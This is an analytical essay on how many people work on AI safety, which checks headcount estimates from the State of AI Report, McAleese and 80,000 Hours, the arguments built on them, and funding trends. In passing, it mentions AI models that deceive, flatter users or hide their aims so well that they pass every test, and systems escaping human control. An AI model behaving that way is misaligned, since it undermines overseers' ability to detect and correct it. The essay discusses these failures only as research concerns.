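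McAleese's total for technical researchers was high for the time. Two other online estimates from 2022 put the number of full-time technical researchers at 100 to 200 and at about 150. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought there were about 100, in roughly ten groups of ten, up from about 30 in 2017. McAleese suggested that his figure was higher partly because he included more organisations. He also wrote that, to be conservative, the order of magnitude was still around 100.

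### Comparing the same organisations

The shares that Hogarth and his co-author published identify four of the seven organisations in the 2021 count, if "HCAI" means CHAI. McAleese estimated the technical safety staff of those four in 2022 as follows.

| Organisation | Estimate | Low bound | High bound | McAleese's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 20 | 5 | 60 | Medium |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5 | 50 | Medium |
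| Anthropic | 15 | 5 | 40 | Low |
| **Three companies** | **55** | **15** | **150** | |
| CHAI | 25 | 5 | 50 | Medium |
| **All four** | **80** | **20** | **200** | |

The companies' total of 55 is close to the 2021 figure of fewer than 50 at the major labs. Adding CHAI brings it to 80, compared with fewer than 100 at all seven organisations a year earlier. This supports the idea that the lower 2021 figure covered only companies, since including an academic group of CHAI's size would push the total well past 50. The counts show no sign of a threefold rise and are consistent with modest growth or none, but the ranges are too wide to tell which.

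They also show that the launch post's claim was almost certainly wrong. Including the 20 non-technical researchers McAleese counted at OpenAI and DeepMind, the three companies had about 75 safety researchers. Even if every high bound were correct, they would have had only 190. McAleese's table has no entries for Google Brain or Meta, so the true total for large labs was probably somewhat higher than 75. But those labs and any others would have needed about 225 safety researchers to bring the total to 300.

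Of the 277 technical researchers in McAleese's estimate, 197 worked outside the four organisations in the table. Only 40 of those 197 belonged to groups that he dated to 2022, such as Conjecture and the Center for AI Safety. The others were independent or worked for groups that mostly existed already, although a few may have been at the three organisations from 2021 that the slides' text doesn't identify. Hogarth and Benaich knew about some of these smaller groups in 2021. Two slides after their count of "leading" organisations, they described Redwood Research as having ten people. Much of the apparent increase from under 100 to 300 therefore came from counting researchers in more places.

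Others also repeated the 2021 figure without its limits. McAleese's list of earlier estimates includes a presentation, very probably the State of AI deck, that put the number of people working full-time on technical alignment at fewer than 100 in 2021. His summary doesn't mention that the count was limited to seven organisations. A reader who compared it with McAleese's own total of 300 would again think the field had tripled in a year.

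McAleese also estimated how fast the whole field had grown. He fitted a curve to the number of technical researchers since 2000 and found growth of about 28% a year. Working back one year from his 2022 total gives:

277 / 1.28 ≈ 216

On this estimate, the field already had more than 200 technical researchers when Hogarth and Benaich counted fewer than 100 at seven organisations. At 28% growth a year, a field triples in about four and a half years. In an update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese lowered the estimated rate to 21%.

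The curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because McAleese had no headcounts for past years. He assumed that each group had grown steadily from zero in its founding year to its size in 2022. The table behind the curve also contains some uncorrected figures, such as 30 researchers at CHAI instead of 25, and adds up to 237 instead of 277.

Applying the same assumption to that table gives about 137 researchers in 2021 and 237 in 2022, a rise of roughly 70%. That is much faster than the long-run rate, but it is exaggerated because the assumption leaves out the staff that Anthropic and Redwood Research already had in 2021, their founding year. Even the exaggerated rise is far less than a threefold increase.

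## What the counts were used to argue, and the objections

### The argument

The counts drew attention because they supplied the missing number in an argument that people worried about AI were already making:

1. AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution may arrive within a few decades.
2. Making it safe requires researchers who work on that problem in particular.
3. Very few people do.
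4. An extra researcher or an extra dollar would therefore do an unusual amount of good.

On slide 157 of the State of AI Report (2021), Hogarth and Benaich asked whether too few researchers were working on alignment, given that such AI "might happen in the next 30 years", but they stopped short of saying so. Organisations such as 80,000 Hours went further and advised people to change careers.

The 30 years came from Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which had a median of 2052. Cotra assumed that a model using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. She estimated how much computation it would take to train one, and then when cheaper chips and better algorithms would make that affordable for someone. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she said that her estimates of the training computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. A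 forecast that uncertain can justify preparing for early arrival, but not planning around 2052. Forecasts have since shortened considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Shorter forecasts make the problem more urgent but leave less time for new people to help. A student who started a five-year doctorate in 2022, on one of the new scholarships that the 2022 report welcomed, would finish in 2027.

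Both reports also cited surveys to show that concern about safety had spread well beyond the people working on it. In the 2021 report's survey, 68% of machine learning researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority. The following year, Hogarth and Benaich cited a different survey's figure of 69% under a heading that said researchers "increasingly" believed safety was a serious concern. A one-point difference between separate surveys is no evidence of an increase, so the rise from 49% in 2016 had already happened by the time of the 2021 report. They also cited a survey of language researchers, in which nearly 40% of those who took a side thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century.

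The surveys support the argument less directly than they seem to. The survey that produced the 68% figure defined safety broadly, so researchers who wanted more safety work did not necessarily want more of the long-term alignment research that the report counted. They could also want more safety work without planning to do it themselves, so broad support can coexist with a tiny headcount.

The step from "very few people" to "unusual good" depends on diminishing returns. Early researchers can pick the most promising questions, and later ones have to take what remains. A simple model makes progress proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, N:

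progress = k · ln N

One more researcher then adds about k / N, so the value of that person depends heavily on the count, which was very uncertain. The 80,000 Hours interval of 100 to 1,500 implies a fifteenfold range in one more person's contribution. The model may also fail for a very small field, where newcomers need experienced people to train them and returns could rise before they fall.

### Who used the figures

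Hogarth returned to the 2021 figures in his *Financial Times* essay of April 2023, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He called the number of alignment researchers "vanishingly small" and contrasted it with the $20 billion that at least eight organisations had raised to pursue AGI. The count was 18 months old by then, and he had since co-published a higher estimate of 300. He gave the year of the count but didn't mention the later estimate.

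After noting that alignment researchers made up a small share of the staff at DeepMind and OpenAI, he also wrote that most of the labs' resources went towards making AI more capable. The claim is plausible, but those shares don't establish it, because the 98% of DeepMind's staff outside alignment included administrators, scientists working on biology and anyone working on nearer-term safety.

Hogarth argued mainly for slowing AI development rather than recruiting more safety researchers. He had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. He also floated a scheme that would let researchers try to build "God-like" AI inside one highly secure facility and make all other attempts illegal. A low count is a reasonable basis for this argument, because slowing capabilities research narrows the gap between capabilities and safety, as adding safety researchers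 does. The argument also doesn't depend on diminishing returns.

Within months he was leading the British government's new Frontier AI Taskforce. Air Street Press' *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (2023) mentions the appointment and says that past editions had warned that the big labs were neglecting safety. The 2021 counts fit that description better than the field-wide count of 300 does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a similar case in 2023 with different numbers. He compared 300 safety researchers with at least 100,000 people in machine learning, and the seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team with its staff of about 400. Scalable alignment means keeping control of AI systems whose work people can no longer judge for themselves. His figure of 300 came from McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*,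 not from the State of AI Report, and he thought it plausible only on a generous count. The replies to his essay and the corrections that readers sent McAleese were therefore not disputes about the report, though several of the corrections also apply to its figures.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that the ratio depends on the denominator. The figures from 2022 and 2023 give very different answers.

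| Safety researchers | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in the field (Hogarth and Benaich) | 8,872 authors at NeurIPS | 30 to 1 |
| 300 technical researchers (Aschenbrenner) | 100,000 people in machine learning | 333 to 1 |
| 7 on OpenAI's scalable alignment team (Aschenbrenner) | 400 staff at OpenAI | 57 to 1 |
| 20 technical safety researchers at OpenAI (McAleese) | 400 staff at OpenAI | 20 to 1 |

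Changing the comparison group makes the field look eleven times more neglected, with the same 300 safety researchers. Aschenbrenner's 100,000 was a guess based partly on the 30,000 people who had attended a single conference. Many of the 100,000 worked on things like medical imaging or fraud detection and were not bringing powerful general AI any closer. The ratios within OpenAI are more relevant to the argument, but they vary almost threefold with the definition of safety work. Safety researchers are still a small minority in every row, so the evidence supports the claim that they are few much better than it supports any particular ratio.

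Another objection is that the counts leave out people who work on present-day harms. In his essay, Hogarth quoted the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, which called talk of existentially dangerous AI "hype" and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. A reader who takes "AI safety" in its everyday sense could wrongly conclude from the counts that almost nobody was trying to prevent harm from AI. The reply is that a narrow question justifies a narrow count, because checking a hiring tool for bias does little to stop a future system from escaping human control. But Hogarth wrote that present and future harms "overlap in important ways", and tools for understanding or testing models can help with both, so the counts exclude some people whose work also helps to prevent future harms.

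Some of the people counted were also improving products. Companies would pay for reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, even if they had no concern about catastrophe. In his essay, Hogarth gave GPT-4's training to refuse harmful requests as an example of what alignment teams do, yet called most progress on alignment "cosmetic". If he was right, his count of those teams overstated how many people worked on the hard part of alignment.

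OpenAI's answer was that human feedback would be a core building block of its plan for aligning AGI, as Hogarth and Benaich reported in 2022. Aschenbrenner doubted that the method would extend to superhuman systems, because it relies on people telling good answers from bad ones. That disagreement is about the value of the work, but how neglected the work is also depends on who would pay for it. If a method helps sell products, companies will fund it anyway, so the argument for extra researchers applies mainly to work with no obvious customer, which none of the headcounts list separately.

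Headcounts also give every researcher equal weight. If 30 of 300 researchers produce half of the progress, each of them contributes nine times as much as each of the other 270, and losing a few would matter more than hiring dozens of average newcomers. Supporters of recruitment can reply that nobody knows in advance who the 30 will be, so a larger field has a better chance of finding them. That is a good reason to expand the field, but doubling the headcount still need not double the progress. Aschenbrenner was more troubled by the research itself than by the number of researchers. He thought much of it was either theory far removed from real models or work on methods likely to fail with superhuman ones.

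The argument also holds only if alignment can be solved. One reader told Aschenbrenner that nobody had shown this, and that the promise of a solution was encouraging companies to press ahead. Aschenbrenner thought so little effort had gone into the problem that the lack of progress was almost no evidence against a solution. He was right about the evidence, but that leaves open whether a solution exists. A low headcount shows that few people have tried, and estimating the next researcher's chance of success requires other evidence, such as experimental results.

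### Counts since October 2022

In January 2023, 80,000 Hours put the number of people working to reduce existential risk from AI at about 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000. This was a third more than the estimate Hogarth and Benaich had used three months earlier. The difference doesn't show that the field grew by a third, because the new range lay within the old one.

McAleese published a new count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in September 2025. It gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents, compared with his 300 and 100 in 2022. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated from their websites how many people they had working on safety.

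The technical figure appears to have doubled, but the two counts cover different things. The 2022 table had a row for about 80 people outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 table has no such row. Excluding that row, the count roughly tripled, from 197 to 604. But some groups in the 2025 table may have existed in 2022 without McAleese knowing about them. The 2025 count also includes work on jailbreaks and AI security, a broader scope than the existential risk work he counted in 2022. The field clearly grew, but how fast is uncertain.

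Much of the new capacity was in government. The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce Hogarth had led, is the largest technical employer in the 2025 table, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical staff. McAleese counted 90 technical safety researchers at the large labs (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) in 2025, still far below the 300 that the launch post had claimed for 2022.

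Readers again found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical full-time equivalents, not the 10 in the table. He also pointed out that the list missed many Chinese groups, as well as academics who worked on safety without describing themselves that way. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre thought only about a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on relevant questions. McAleese agreed that he had estimated how many people worked at AI safety organisations and used that as a proxy for the size of the field.

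The omissions could be large. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page from EA Crux Project, 80,000 Hours thinks that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks once researchers at big labs and in academia are included. That group is broader than McAleese's, so both estimates can be right. On the simple model above, growth from 400 people to 1,100 would have cut the value of one more person by almost two thirds, and growth to 3,000 would have cut it by 87%.

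No comparable headcount for 2026 has replaced McAleese's. The launch essay for *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) discusses safety at length but gives no number of researchers. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will complete AI safety research training programmes in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field a year earlier. Many of these programmes reportedly accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If so, the field lacks places, and perhaps supervisors, more than it lacks people who want to join.

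### Following the money

Spending is a second measure of neglect. On slide 99 of the 2022 report, Hogarth and Benaich compared philanthropic and venture funding for safety with funding for capabilities. They found that safety funding was rising rapidly but still smaller than DeepMind's 2018 operating costs. Counting Anthropic's fundraising as capabilities money would have widened the gap.

The slide names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried as the main sources of the growth. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, a month after the report came out. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, which cites *The New York Times*, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, many of which faced having to return the money. About $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic, so the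 grants at risk were much smaller than the total.

They still mattered to a field of this size. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the average annual increase in safety grants at about $13 million. It covers only the main funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers where they do the most good, and leaves out academic grants and spending by the labs. It also warns that some of the FTX grants in its data may never have reached the recipients. Hogarth and Benaich had no reason to foresee a fraud, but the phrase "funding secured" in the slide's heading was too confident for a field that relied so heavily on two donors.

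The State of AI Report scorecard cites only Anthropic's fundraising as evidence for the prediction of more than $100 million for alignment organisations. A later edition (Air Street Press, 2025) put the combined 2025 budgets of the 11 major American safety organisations at $133 million. Without Anthropic, dedicated groups therefore seem unlikely to have attracted over $100 million in new investment by October 2023, though the 2025 figure leaves out groups in other countries.

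Benaich added that frontier labs "burn" more than $133 million in a day. Taken literally, this means more than $48 billion a year, and the essay doesn't specify which labs or costs he included. Like the 2021 headcount, the $133 million covers a selected list of organisations, not the whole field. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, alone gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

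The bulletin's figures for 2026 are much higher. The four funders expected to give the most, Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic, together gave about $490 million in 2025 and were on course for $1.7 billion in 2026. Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. The definition is also broad, since the OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Individual organisations have still grown quickly. The Fund for Alignment Research, one of the new labs on slide 98 in 2022, is now FAR.AI and announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025.

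The case for giving money has therefore weakened more than the case for becoming a researcher, at least for the kinds of work these funders support. Safety may still be badly underfunded relative to capabilities, where spending has also risen enormously. But funding has changed too much since 2022 for donors to rely on that year's slide.

### When AI agents do alignment research

All these headcounts rest on the assumption that people do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

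A lab with 20 safety researchers and thousands of such agents could now run more experiments than the entire field could in 2022. The number of people matters most for the jobs that the agents did not do in this experiment, such as deciding which failures to study and working out how to measure them. Those jobs are especially hard for the failures that worry safety researchers most, because a model that hides its aims well may score perfectly on every existing test.

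Agents also speed up capabilities research. Benaich cites an internal Anthropic index in which the company's model Claude led 26% of measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, while people set the tasks and supervised. If agents make safety and capabilities research each ten times faster, safety falls no further behind in relative terms, but people have less time to notice and correct mistakes. The balance between the two now depends heavily on how labs divide their computing power, which a count of employees can't measure.
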